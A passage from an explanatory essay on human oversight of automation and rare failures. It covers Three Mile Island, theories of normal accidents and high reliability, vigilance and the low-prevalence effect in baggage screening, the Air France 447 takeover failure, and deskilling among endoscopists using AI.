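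Operators can learn from a near miss at another plant only if they hear about it. At Three Mile Island, reports from other plants could take months to reach the training department, and months more could pass before anyone read them. The department held one two-hour class a year on what had happened at other plants.

### What a simulator can rehearse

Better communication would have put the Davis-Besse incident into the simulator, but instructors can still rehearse only the failures that somebody has thought of, and there are far too many possible combinations to practise one by one. If a plant had 100 components that could each fail in one way, there would be 4,950 possible pairs of failures and 161,700 groups of three. A crew that practised one pair an hour, for 40 hours a year, would need about 124 years to get through the pairs.

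Most of these combinations would be harmless, and many would affect the core in the same way, so engineers do not need to examine each one separately. But they do have to decide which to study. Before the accident, the NRC required companies applying for a licence to analyse accidents caused by a single failure, but not accidents in which two systems failed independently. Within the first 15 seconds, the crew at Three Mile Island faced a loss of feedwater, emergency valves that were closed, a stuck relief valve and a misleading light.

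Freudenburg made a related criticism of risk estimates. Analysts who estimate each component's chance of failure separately can miss problems that arise only when two faults coincide.

The Rasmussen study of 1975 had nevertheless considered small leaks. It found that leaks of about this size were much more likely than large pipe breaks and could have the same consequences. The President's Commission argued that, based on the study's figures, an accident like the one at Three Mile Island should have been expected within the 400 reactor-years that American plants had already run. This claim is hard to reconcile with the study's much lower estimate of the probability of a core melt, and is more plausible if it refers only to the leak. The NRC had not used the study systematically when it reviewed designs.

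Like Bainbridge, the President's Commission wanted training to go beyond drills, so that operators understood the plant well enough to respond to combinations of small failures. Such training is harder to test than a drill, because examiners can only set unfamiliar problems that they have thought of.

### Procedures that begin with symptoms

Emergency procedures at the time generally required operators to diagnose the event, such as a leaking pipe, a stuck valve or a loss of feedwater, and then follow the instructions for it. If the diagnosis was wrong, they could carry out every step correctly and still be following the wrong procedure. In the years after the accident, American nuclear plants adopted procedures based on symptoms. Operators now start by checking whether the core is in danger, using measurements that show, for example, whether its water is close to boiling and whether the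 steam generators are removing heat. They act to correct the dangerous condition and can look for its cause at the same time.

The margin to boiling is how far the water's temperature is below its boiling point, which falls as pressure drops. At the reactor's normal pressure of about 2,155 pounds per square inch, water boils at roughly 645°F, so water at 580°F has a margin of about 65 degrees. At 1,000 pounds per square inch, water boils at about 545°F, so the same water would turn to steam. An operator told to keep full injection running until the margin is adequate does not need to know where the leak is, or even that there is one. The control room at Three Mile Island displayed both temperature and pressure, but nothing on the panel combined them to show that the water was boiling.

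Such a rule would very probably have saved the core, since continued injection was enough to prevent the damage. This is the clearest argument for the new procedures, though it comes from the accident they were meant to prevent. Accident statistics can't show how much the procedures have helped in general, because core damage is too rare and any fall in its frequency could also be due to the better training, simulators and control rooms that the industry introduced after 1979.

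Symptom-based procedures also depend on engineers choosing the right symptoms. The operators cut the injection in response to a misleading symptom, the rising level in the pressurizer. Several other instruments went off their scales during the accident. A crew with no reliable reading of temperature or pressure would have to work out what was happening much as the 1979 crew did.

### Perrow's normal accidents

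Perrow thought some accidents would defeat any set of procedures. His theory, which he developed after Three Mile Island, rests on two properties of a system. Interactive complexity means that separate failures can combine in ways nobody planned for and operators cannot immediately understand. Tight coupling means that a change in one part quickly affects others, which leaves little time to work out what is wrong. He argued that systems with both properties will eventually have accidents that nobody can foresee or prevent. He called these accidents "normal" because they follow from the nature of the system, even if they are rare.

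Extra safety equipment may not help, because it makes a system more complicated. Perrow's critics Dulac and colleagues accept this point and cite the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan. In 1966 a piece of zirconium that engineers had added as a safety feature broke loose and blocked the flow of coolant, and part of the core melted. Perrow concluded that people should not build such systems if an accident would be catastrophic.

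Perrow's theory implies that training will be least useful in the accidents that matter most. Instructors can prepare operators for familiar failures, but a drilled response may be harmful when the failure only looks familiar. Perrow also saw a conflict in how a company should organise its operators, and it is hard to train people for both sides of it. In a complex system they need freedom to respond to surprises, but in a tightly coupled one they need central control, because any action may affect other parts of the plant.

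Freudenburg thought Three Mile Island would count as a normal accident, and the crew could not understand it at the time. Yet at least three people had described its most important feature more than a year before, and a short written instruction might have prevented the damage. The President's Commission also called an accident like this "eventually inevitable", but it blamed the poor training, confusing procedures and badly designed control room it had found. Those problems can be fixed without abandoning nuclear power. Three Mile Island is therefore better evidence that organisations ignore warnings than that some accidents are unforeseeable.

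### The high-reliability school

Other researchers doubted that such accidents were inevitable, because some organisations seemed to avoid them. Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts, Karl Weick and their colleagues studied aircraft carriers, American air traffic control, electricity grids and firefighting teams. According to a summary of their work in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, by Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, these "high-reliability organisations" give safety a high priority, pay close attention to small problems, know their technology thoroughly and have more than one person check important tasks. In a crisis they let the people closest to the problem make decisions, and on a carrier even the lowest-ranking sailor can stop an aircraft from landing.

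This school is more hopeful about training. Its members think that simulations, stories and other people's experiences can replace first-hand experience of disasters. Staff who hear regularly about near misses should be quicker to recognise one. On this view, the managers at Three Mile Island had the material they needed in the reports from Davis-Besse and failed to use it.

The accident fits that account well, since the plant did almost none of what these researchers recommend. But this does not show that following their recommendations would have been enough to prevent the accident.

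### Leveson's criticism of both

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and her colleagues argue that the two schools have been discussing different kinds of system. Perrow classified whole industries as complex and tightly coupled, but plants within one industry can have very different designs. They also point out that his classification does not match accident records. He rated commercial aviation as complex and tightly coupled, yet it is very safe, and he rated mining relatively low, yet it has always been dangerous. Perrow admitted that he might have judged a system's complexity partly by how often it had accidents.

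The comparison with mining is weaker evidence against Perrow's theory than it appears, because the theory is about accidents caused by unexpected interactions and many mining deaths have simpler causes. Leveson has a stronger objection to his conclusion. Perrow showed that adding backups has limits, but engineers can also remove a hazard, simplify a design or separate its parts so that a failure does not spread. Dulac and colleagues add that people can limit the harm from an accident without predicting its cause, for example by carrying lifeboats on a ship.

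Leveson and colleagues object that the high-reliability school chose organisations with good records and then assumed that their practices explained the records. These organisations also had unusual advantages. La Porte and a co-author wrote that their staff knew almost everything technical about their work, which is not true of people running a new technology. The aircraft carriers were operating in peacetime, when a captain could delay flights with little consequence. Air traffic control is safe largely because its designers divided the sky into separate sectors and kept aircraft far apart, so a controller usually has time to correct a mistake.

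Leveson also distinguishes reliability from safety. A component is reliable if it does what its specification requires, and a system is safe if it avoids unacceptable losses. In 1999 the Mars Polar Lander crashed although its parts had worked as specified. Its software mistook a normal signal from the unfolding legs for a landing and shut down the engines too early. By the same definitions, operators who reduce injection as they were trained to are acting reliably but unsafely.

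Leveson and colleagues reject the general advice to trust people on the front line, because those people may not know how their actions will affect the rest of the system. Stopping a landing on an aircraft carrier is nearly always safe, but a pilot who abandons a landing at a busy airport may fly towards an aircraft taking off from another runway. The researchers therefore recommend that engineers work out emergency responses for the system as a whole and that operators practise them. Where operators must depart from a procedure, they need information about the whole system. At Three Mile Island, they would have needed at least a light showing the valve's real position and a display showing how close the coolant was to boiling.

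These recommendations still require someone to analyse the hazards correctly, and the analyst may overlook the same combination as the instructor. Leveson's method starts from the unsafe conditions that engineers must prevent, such as an uncovered core, so it depends less on a complete list of causes. Dulac and colleagues report applying it to the Space Shuttle programme, drug safety and outpatient surgery. Those projects show that analysts can use the method in practice, but not that it prevents accidents.

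In *Safety-III*, Leveson (2026) extends the argument to healthcare. She contrasts her approach with high-reliability practices and with Safety-II, which studies why work usually goes well. She says that many industries, especially aviation, have used systems methods to cut their accident rates significantly. Aviation has become much safer, but airlines and manufacturers also improved engines, navigation and pilot training over the same decades, so the trend alone cannot show how much of the gain came from her approach.

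## Watching for what almost never appears: experiments and baggage screening

An airport baggage screener may look at a thousand X-ray images in a shift without seeing one real weapon. In experiments, people who search for rare targets miss a larger share of them than people who search for common ones. Their attention fades, they demand more evidence before reporting something rare, and they turn to other work when checking rarely finds anything. Employers can partly counter this by inserting pictures of weapons into the images of real bags, but only for dangers that somebody knows how to imitate.

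Recovery suffers as a result, since nobody can stop a failure that nobody has noticed.

### The clock test and fading attention

During the Second World War the psychologist Norman Mackworth studied why radar operators missed faint signals. In his clock test, published in 1948, people spent two hours watching a pointer move round a blank dial in regular steps. They had to respond whenever it took a double step, which happened rarely and at irregular intervals. They missed more double steps after the first half hour than during it. Sharpe and Tyndall (2025), in *The Sustained Attention Paradox*, call this decline, known as the vigilance decrement, one of the most robust findings in research on attention.

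Psychologists still disagree about why people get worse at watching over time. One theory is that watching uses up a limited supply of mental resources. Sharpe and Tyndall object that the decline often starts too quickly for this, and that people recover after a short break. Another theory is that a monotonous task becomes automatic and the mind wanders, but this does not explain why people also decline at complex and engaging tasks. The cause matters in practice because a tired watcher needs an easier task or a rest, while a bored one might do better with a harder task.

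Hamann and Carstengerdes (2024) found some direct evidence that attention drifts. They put 31 students with no flying experience through a 90-minute simulated flight. The students changed course on spoken cues and corrected the altitude, while the autopilot did everything else. The students' mind wandering rose from 11% at the start to 29% at the end.

Employers could largely prevent fading attention by changing watchers every few minutes, but people miss rare targets even when they can look for as long as they like.

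### The prevalence effect

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, studied tasks such as looking for knives in luggage or tumours in breast X-rays. They asked people to look for a tool in cluttered images made of overlapping, semi-transparent photographs. A screener can keep examining an image until ready to move on, whereas the signal in a clock test quickly disappears.

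The researchers varied the target's prevalence, the share of images that contain it. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, a later paper that restates the results, people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did, a rise known as the prevalence effect.

In 10,000 images, a 7% miss rate means 350 missed targets if half the images contain a target, and a 30% miss rate means 30 if only 1% do. Each target was therefore more than four times as likely to be missed when targets were rare, but the total number of misses fell by more than 90%. Automation that makes failures rarer could likewise make the people watching for them more likely to miss each one, while reducing the total number they miss.

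The pattern also appears with images of luggage. Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers* describes an experiment in which members of the public looked for guns and knives in X-rayed bags. They missed about 20% of the threats when 20 of 40 bags contained one, and about 40% when the same 20 threats were spread among 1,000 bags.

Studying much rarer targets takes far more trials than a laboratory can run, so researchers turned to Airport Scanner, a smartphone game in which players search bags for illegal items. *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect* draws on millions of these searches. Of the game's 78 illegal items, 30 each appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players found these only 27% of the time, compared with 92% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*.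 Some of the gap may reflect unfamiliarity, since players had seen the rarest items only a few times, and real screeners have the same difficulty.

### How rarity moves the threshold

Signal detection theory separates two reasons for missing a target. The watcher may be unable to tell the target from the background, or may notice something suspicious but decide the evidence is too weak to report. The theory assumes that each image gives the watcher some amount of evidence, and that the watcher reports a target whenever the evidence exceeds a threshold.

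Suppose harmless bags have an average evidence score of 0, bags with weapons have an average of 3, and the scores in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The curves overlap, so some harmless bags score higher than some bags with weapons, and no threshold avoids every error.

A bag with a weapon is e^(3x − 4.5) times as likely as a harmless bag to get a score of x. To make as few errors as possible, a screener should report a bag when this ratio exceeds the odds against a weapon. If half the bags contain weapons, the odds are 1 to 1 and the best threshold is a score of 1.5. The screener then misses 7% of weapons, as people did in the 2005 experiment. If 1% of bags contain weapons, the odds against are 99 to 1 and the best threshold rises to about 3.03.

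The table shows what different thresholds would do with 10,000 bags, 100 of which contain weapons.

| Threshold | Weapons missed | False alarms | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 (best at 50% prevalence) | 7 | 661 | 668 |
| 2.48 (gives a 30% miss rate) | 30 | 66 | 96 |
| 3.03 (best at 1% prevalence) | 51 | 12 | 63 |

The screener can see equally well in all three rows. Raising the threshold from 1.5 to 3.03 cuts total errors by about 90% but lets more than half the weapons through. If only one bag in a million contained a weapon, the threshold with the fewest errors would be about 6.1, and the screener would miss 99.9% of weapons.

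That is a bad policy because it treats a missed weapon as no worse than a needless bag search. If a miss does 99 times as much harm as a false alarm, the best threshold at 1% prevalence goes back to 1.5. At one weapon in a million bags, a miss would have to do about a million times as much harm to justify the same threshold. A bomb on an aircraft may do that much harm, but a screener sees false alarms and delayed passengers every day and will probably never see the harm from a miss.

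Experiments give good evidence that such a shift happens. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* compares radiologists with non-experts. Both groups miss more targets and raise fewer false alarms when targets are rare. Simply becoming worse at telling targets from background would not explain the drop in false alarms.

However, several studies found the shift too small to explain all the extra misses, according to a summary of work on the prevalence effect in Grantome, a database of research grants. People also seem to stop searching sooner. Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, describes shorter searches of images without a target as a typical result of low prevalence. Stopping early rarely causes a miss when few images contain a target. In one experiment, people who could correct their previous answer caught many of their mistakes,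 which suggests that they had answered too hastily. But forcing people to respond more slowly did not reliably help in other experiments, so haste is probably only part of the cause.

*Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) suggests that wandering attention explains much of the rest. The data came from 60 people who searched online for a T among Ls. Each completed 1,420 searches, with a target in either 10% or 50% of them. After a quarter of the searches, they reported whether they had been thinking about the task. People missed more targets when their minds had wandered, and mind wandering accounted for most of the prevalence effect in most of the analyses.

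Some of the statistical comparisons favoured a model in which prevalence had no effect. Dewis and colleagues rejected that reading because it would contradict two decades of research, and concluded that prevalence acts partly through mind wandering and partly directly. They assigned people to different prevalences but could not control how much their minds wandered, so something else, such as tiredness, might have caused both the mind wandering and the misses. If they are right, though, a remedy that only lowers the threshold will still leave many misses.

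### Neglecting automation that hardly ever fails

In these searches people had one job. Operators of automated systems usually have several, and must decide how much attention each deserves.

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh tested this in 1993 with people who were not pilots. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* (Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian, 2017) describes the experiment as the first empirical evidence of complacency. Participants used a flight simulation with three tasks: keeping a marker on target, managing fuel and monitoring the engines. When they monitored the engines by hand, they detected more than 70% of faults. In the main condition, automation monitored the engines while they did the other two tasks themselves. They still had to notice when the automation missed a fault, but they detected far fewer faults than before.

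The drop disappeared when supervising the automation was the participants' only task. Evidently they could recognise the failures but had been focusing on the tasks that needed constant attention.

The experiment also varied how reliable the automation was. Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues (2019) report in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* that people doing several tasks were most complacent when reliability was high and constant. They cite another study in which people noticed more failures when the automation was less reliable, but still fewer than when they did the work by hand. Making automation less reliable is not a solution, because it keeps people alert by failing more often.

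Other researchers moved the automated task to the centre of the screen, and people still neglected it. Merritt and colleagues also cite eye-movement studies in which operators who missed failures had looked less at the automated task. They note that looking at it less may be a rational strategy when the automation is very reliable.

Whether it is rational to neglect a gauge depends on the harm a missed failure would do. Suppose that checking the gauge costs $1 in lost work and has a one in 100,000 chance of catching a failure. If the failure would cost $10,000, a check saves 10 cents on average and isn't worth making. If the failure would cost $1 million, a check saves $10 on average and is worth making. In both cases the operator finds nothing in 99,999 checks out of 100,000, and so learns from experience alone to stop checking. Neglect becomes complacency when the operator checks less often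 than the possible harm warrants. An investigator who calls an operator complacent should therefore be able to say how often the operator ought to have checked, not just that the operator missed a failure.

### Whether real work is less dull

Critics of laboratory studies have long objected that few people stare at one display for hours at work. Pilots talk to air traffic controllers, read checklists and operate equipment, and this variety might keep them alert.

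*Vigilance impossible* (Casner and Schooler, 2015) tested this with 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots, who had flown nearly 18,000 hours on average. In a full-motion simulator, each acted as the monitoring pilot, who watches while a colleague flies. Monitoring pilots must call out when the aircraft approaches or leaves an assigned altitude. Each pilot had to make nine of these callouts over two arrivals and one approach, each lasting about 16 minutes.

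The pilots missed 35 of the 142 callouts that the researchers recorded (25%), and only one pilot made all nine. They did no worse at the end of a flight segment than at the beginning. The segments were short, but in laboratory tests most of the vigilance decrement appears within 15 minutes. The critics were therefore partly right, since the decrement did not appear in this more realistic study.

But the interruptions that broke up the monitoring also caused pilots to miss callouts. Pilots made 82% of their callouts when they were only monitoring as the callout came due, and 42% when they were talking or operating equipment.

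Uninterrupted pilots often thought about something other than the flight. About every two minutes, the researchers asked them whether their thoughts were on the flight. They reported unrelated thoughts 43% of the time when they had no other task and 10% of the time when they were busy. During approaches, they fitted 32 of their 38 unrelated thoughts into the gaps between altitude assignments and made their callouts as usual. Arrivals had few such gaps, and pilots made 91% of callouts when they next reported thinking about the flight, but 68% when they next reported thinking about something else.

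The most useful result for designers is that being assigned to monitor rather than fly seems to have affected pilots' attention more than the automation did. With the autopilot doing as much as it could, both pilots were in effect watching it, yet pilots reported stray thoughts 21% of the time when they were officially flying and 41% when they were monitoring. The monitoring pilot's mind wandered about as often whether the other pilot used the autopilot or flew by hand. Safety drivers in self-driving cars, such as the one in the fatal 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, and people legally required to oversee AI systems have a role similar to the monitoring pilot's.

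The study tested altitude callouts, which are routine on every flight, rather than rare failures. A rare failure might set off an alarm that is harder to miss, or it might be a slow change that nobody expects. A missed callout is also much less serious than an accident, and the other pilot had been told not to volunteer help. Casner and Schooler linked 23 of the 35 misses to interruptions, stray thoughts or both, and the other 12 are unexplained.

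In *Mission Impossible?*, UC Santa Barbara's press release about the study, Casner called monitoring "a job for a robot, not a human being". A computer would certainly be better at noticing that an aircraft had reached an assigned altitude. But Bainbridge's question still applies, because somebody then has to notice when the computer fails, and it will probably fail less often than the pilots did.

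The prevalence experiments are open to a similar objection. Paavola and Moore (2025) point out in *The effect of prevalence in a continuous monitoring task with dynamic scenes* that standard search studies use still displays in separate trials of about two seconds, whereas a lifeguard watches a moving scene continuously. The miss rates from those studies may therefore not carry over to work like lifeguarding.

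### Whether experts do better

Students and online volunteers have little at stake and little training. Experts should be better at telling a tumour from harmless tissue, or a gun from a hairdryer. In the earlier example, greater skill would raise the average score for a bag with a weapon from 3 to 4. A screener making as few errors as possible would then miss 2% of weapons instead of 7% at 50% prevalence, and 20% instead of 51% at 1% prevalence. Experts would therefore still miss a much larger share of weapons when weapons are rare.

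Radiologists show the same pattern. WBUR (2011), a Boston radio station, reported an experiment at Brigham and Women's Hospital in which researchers slipped 100 test cases, half of them with cancer, into radiologists' normal work. The radiologists knew about the experiment but not which scans belonged to it. They missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic, where cancer was rare, and 12% when they read the same 100 cases in one sitting. Wolfe, one of the researchers, said the important result was the difference between the two rates, and warned against treating 30% as the hospital's real error rate. Prevalence may not explain the whole difference, since radiologists reading the cases in one sitting knew that somebody would mark every answer.

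Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013) found in *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners* that trained screeners also miss rare targets. These screeners were new to the job, so the result does not show whether years of practice would reduce the misses.

Experience does not seem to prevent fading attention either. Sharpe and Tyndall cite studies in which lifeguards became significantly worse at detecting drowning within 10 minutes, whatever their experience. Elite soldiers and practised meditators can stay attentive for longer than most people, but they also have lapses. Sharpe and Tyndall conclude that perfect vigilance is impossible, but an employer also needs to know how large the lapses are, which varies between jobs. Other research they cite suggests that industrial operators can control a process directly for up to 45 minutes before their attention falls significantly.

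Experience may even make some lapses start sooner. The students' attention drifted gradually during the 90-minute flight, but the airline pilots reported stray thoughts from the start of each segment. Casner and Schooler suggest that the pilots already knew how seldom they would need to pay attention, while novices have to learn this during the flight.

### Planting weapons in baggage images

Airport baggage screening has all these problems. Bags arrive continuously, real weapons are rare, and waiting passengers put screeners under pressure to work quickly. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates as high as 95% for baggage screeners. That figure is a maximum, not an average, but it explains why researchers have looked hard for remedies.

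The same paper describes seven remedies that Wolfe and other researchers tested, including having two people search together, slowing people down, and mixing common targets with rare ones. Only one increased detection of rare targets. It interrupted normal work with bursts of searches in which targets were common and people learned whether they had answered correctly. The bursts also increased false alarms, as signal detection theory predicts when a threshold falls.

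Rewards can help a little. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, people found rare targets faster and more accurately when rewards differed between targets than when every target had the same reward. But prevalence still influenced their searches more than reward did.

Airports can make targets more common without putting real weapons in luggage. Software inserts a stored picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. If the screener reports the item, a message explains that it was a test, and the software can also alert a screener who misses it. This feedback matters as much as the higher prevalence, because screeners normally never find out when they let a real weapon through.

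Suppose that one bag in a million contains a real bomb and the software adds a picture of a bomb to the X-ray image of every 50th bag. A screener who checks 1,000 bags a shift would see about 20 planted bombs each shift and one real bomb about every 1,000 shifts. If planted and real bombs look alike, the screener has to use the same threshold for both. In the earlier example, the threshold that produces the fewest errors would fall from 6.1 to 2.8, and the screener would miss 42% of bombs instead of 99.9%.

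That is a great improvement but still a poor result, because volunteers in the luggage experiment missed about 40% of threats when one bag in 50 (2%) contained one. Planting test bombs in half of all bags would match the condition in which volunteers missed fewer threats, but the screener would spend much of the day on tests while the queue grew. Screeners should do better than these figures suggest if their employer penalises a missed test more heavily than a false alarm.

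Laboratory trials support the principle. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports that scattering searches with known targets among ordinary ones, and telling people afterwards whether they had been right, reduced the prevalence effect. The benefit could be smaller at a checkpoint, because screeners do the job for years and may learn to recognise the stored pictures.

### Dangers that nobody can imitate

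After the probe trials, the same researchers had people search for two rare targets, a T and an O, and varied how often each appeared in the tests. People improved most at finding the letter that appeared more often. Practice at finding one target helped only a little with finding the other, although both were simple letters.

Airport Scanner players regularly saw illegal items, but this did not make them good at finding the items that almost never appeared. Similarly, a screener whose software inserts 20 images of guns a shift may become very good at finding guns and still miss a kind of explosive that isn't in the software's library.

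Unforeseen dangers are rare, and without a picture of one, an employer can only tell people to look for anything dangerous. *How did I miss that?*, a study of how radiologists overlook abnormalities they were not looking for, compared specific targets with broad categories of target in an experiment with 12 people. When the two were equally common, the error rate was 9% for specific targets and 23% for categories. When the categories were rarer, people missed 37.5% of those targets and 5% of the specific ones. The gap closed only when the categories were four times as common as the specific targets.

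Planted tests must also be harmless. A false picture of a gun delays screening by a few seconds, but a false reading in a working reactor's control room might lead operators to shut down equipment that the plant needs. Nuclear plants therefore run such tests on simulators, where operators know to expect a fault and watch more closely than they would on an ordinary shift. Simulators also leave out some faults, as the one used to train the Three Mile Island crew did.

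Test scores can then give false reassurance. Suppose the planted pictures cover 90% of the kinds of weapon people might bring, and a screener detects those kinds 95% of the time but the rest only 20% of the time. The employer's records would show a 95% detection rate, but an attacker who knew which weapons the tests left out would face a rate of 20%.

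## Air France 447: taking over when the automation hands back control

On 1 June 2009, the autopilot of Air France flight 447 disconnected over the Atlantic. An alarm sounded and one of the pilots took the controls at once. Four minutes and 23 seconds later, the aircraft hit the sea, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the aircraft's speed sensors for about a minute, but the engines and flight controls worked normally throughout.

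Unlike the watchers in the previous section, these pilots noticed the failure immediately, but their takeover still failed. The three main explanations are that they lacked flying skill, that they were too surprised to think clearly, and that the aircraft gave them poor information. Each explanation suggests a different remedy.

### From the disconnection to the sea

The *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by the BEA, France's air accident investigation agency, reconstructs the flight from recorders found on the seabed 23 months after the crash. The Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with three pilots, so that one could rest. The captain left the cockpit at about 2:02 a.m., as the aircraft was entering a belt of storms near the equator. The less experienced co-pilot, who had 2,936 flying hours, was the pilot flying. The other, with 6,547 hours, was the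 monitoring pilot.

An airliner's computers calculate its speed from the difference between the pressure of the air entering forward-facing tubes, called Pitot probes, and the pressure of the surrounding air. A bigger difference means a higher speed. In some clouds, ice crystals collect inside a probe faster than its heater can melt them. The measured pressure then drops, and so does the speed on the pilots' displays. BEA gives the example of an A330 at 35,000 feet whose displayed speed falls from a correct 272 knots to 97 knots and whose displayed altitude falls by about 300 feet. Such blockages usually clear within a minute or two.

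The A330 has three speed measurements, and its flight control computers normally use the middle one. They discard a reading that differs too much from the other two, and reject all three if the remaining two then disagree. When this happened on flight 447, the autopilot and automatic throttle disconnected and the flight controls switched from "normal law" to "alternate law".

A wing stalls when its angle of attack, the angle at which it meets the air, is too steep. It then loses lift, and the pilot has to lower the nose to recover. Under normal law, the computers limit the angle of attack, so the aircraft cannot stall even if the pilot holds the stick fully back. Under alternate law, the aircraft loses this protection and the pilots have only a stall warning.

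| Time | Aircraft | Crew |
|---|---|---|
| 2:10:05 | Autopilot disconnects; aircraft rolls 8 degrees to the right in two seconds | The pilot flying takes the controls and raises the nose |
| 2:10:16 | Displayed speed has fallen from about 275 knots to 60 | The monitoring pilot says they have lost the speeds |
| 2:10:23 | Climbing at 6,000 feet a minute | The monitoring pilot reads out system messages, then notices the climb and asks for a descent |
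| 2:10:36 | Left-hand speed display is correct again, at 223 knots | The pilot flying has lowered the nose, but not enough to stop the climb |
| 2:10:51 | Stall warning starts and sounds for 54 seconds | The pilot flying selects full thrust and raises the nose |
| About 2:11:42 | Falling through 35,000 feet at 10,000 feet a minute | The captain returns |
| 2:14:28 | Hits the sea | |

The stall warning stopped as the captain returned to the cockpit, although the aircraft was in a deep stall. Its measured speed had dropped below 60 knots. At such speeds there may be too little airflow for the angle-of-attack sensors, so the computers treat the readings as invalid and give no stall warning. When the pilot flying later lowered the nose, which was the correct action, the readings became valid and the warning started again. At least twice he responded by wrongly raising the nose, and the warning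 stopped.

The crew had much less than four minutes to recover. The continuous stall warning began 46 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, and lowering the nose firmly at that point would still have worked. By about 2:12 the angle of attack was around 40 degrees, and BEA thought only an extremely purposeful crew with a good understanding of the situation might have recovered. The co-pilots therefore had just under two minutes to act, and the captain had about 20 seconds.

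At first, the pilots needed to know only that their speed displays were wrong and would probably recover soon, and that until then they could keep the nose and the engine power close to where they had been. When BEA simulated the flight without inputs from the pilot flying, the aircraft slowly rolled to one side but its altitude changed little, so gentle corrections to keep the wings level would have been enough. Once the stall warning sounded, the pilots also needed to know that it was genuine and that the computers no longer prevented a stall. Air France had a procedure for unreliable airspeed, but neither co-pilot called for it.

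### Skills lost and skills never learned

The pilot flying moved the stick from side to side almost as far as it would go, and he raised the nose from about 2.5 degrees above the horizon to 11 in ten seconds. BEA called his first nose-up inputs abrupt and excessive. An aircraft cruising at high altitude has little margin for such handling. At the speed of flight 447, increasing the angle of attack by about 1.5 degrees is enough to set off the stall warning.

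Skill decay is one obvious possible explanation. Long-haul pilots spend most of their time supervising an autopilot and rarely take off or land. In the six months before the accident, the monitoring pilot had flown 204 hours and made nine landings. An internal Air France review had also found that some long-haul pilots had poor flying skills.

But a skill can decay only if a pilot once had it, and neither co-pilot had received in-flight training in flying by hand at high altitude. They had practised stalls at around 10,000 feet, where a pilot sees the speed fall well below normal before the warning sounds. One extra degree in the angle of attack corresponds to a loss of about 5 knots near the ground but about 25 knots in cruise, so a pilot who judges the danger by how far the speed has fallen will misjudge how close the stall is. The co-pilots could not have learned this on the job either,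 because autopilots fly almost all of every cruise. Automation had probably kept them from learning the skill in the first place, and a refresher course in ordinary hand flying would not have taught it.

For *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747-400 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft by hand fairly well, even if they said they seldom practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding what to do next and recognising that an instrument had failed. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying tended to do worse at these tasks.

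The study had no earlier measurements of the pilots, so it could not show directly how much skill they had lost. Its results still fit flight 447 quite well, because the crew first had to recognise an instrument failure and never fully did. The crew's poor handling of the aircraft fits less well, though the simulator study did not test the sudden loss of an autopilot at the limit of what the aircraft could do.

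A takeover can also go badly when the person's skills are intact. Gouraud and colleagues cite laboratory work in which people who had been removed from control of a system reacted more slowly and less accurately when it failed. They also cite evidence that air traffic controllers were poor at detecting conflicts between aircraft when they watched recorded traffic passively. Bainbridge described a delay while an operator works out what the system is doing, and more practice at flying by hand would not remove it.

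### Endoscopists before and after AI

A study of colonoscopy, in which doctors examine the bowel with a camera, provides evidence of skill decay outside aviation. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied how well doctors who regularly used AI to find growths performed without it. They measured the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma (a growth that can turn into cancer).

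Four Polish centres introduced the AI at the end of 2021 and then randomly assigned examinations to be done with or without it, according to The Hospitalist, a medical news outlet. The researchers compared unaided examinations from the three months before the AI arrived with those from the three months after. Nineteen doctors, who had each done more than 2,000 procedures, performed 795 of these examinations in the first period and 648 in the second, according to Ynetnews' *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors’ tumor detection skills, study finds*.

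The detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop with a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, according to the medical publisher HMP Global Learning Network. Doctors found adenomas in about 60 fewer patients per 1,000 unaided examinations, but the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 16 to 105. The statistical model also included the patients' age and sex, which affect how likely they are to have adenomas.

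The centres assigned examinations at random in the second period, so doctors could not reserve AI for the difficult patients. But the main comparison was between two periods, and no group of doctors went through both without using AI. A change in workload or in the mix of patients could therefore explain some of the fall. Scimex, a science news service, reports that the researchers stressed the limits of an observational study.

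Even if AI caused the fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Three months is a short time to forget something practised thousands of times. According to Scientific American, the researchers suggest that continuous use of such tools can make clinicians less motivated and less focused when they work without them. Such a change might reverse much faster than a loss of skill. In the same article, Yuichi Mori, one of the researchers, says that more studies are needed and that deskilling has no established remedy.

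The study also does not show that patients were worse off overall. Suppose that AI raises the detection rate by six points when it is on, and that relying on it lowers the rate by six points when it is off. Doctors who used AI in 99% of examinations would find adenomas in about 59 more patients per 1,000 than before, and those who used it in half would find the same number as before. Unaided skill matters most where the AI is often unavailable, or where it tends to fail in the cases where failure does the most harm.

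### Surprise

The alarm on flight 447 interrupted a quiet cruise at night. The pilot flying was already uneasy about the storms and had repeatedly suggested climbing above the cloud, but the captain had left without giving a clear answer. BEA thought that any crew would have been surprised, and that the shock helped explain the large first stick movements. The pilot flying may also have been trying to regain the 300 feet that the altimeter wrongly showed the aircraft had lost.

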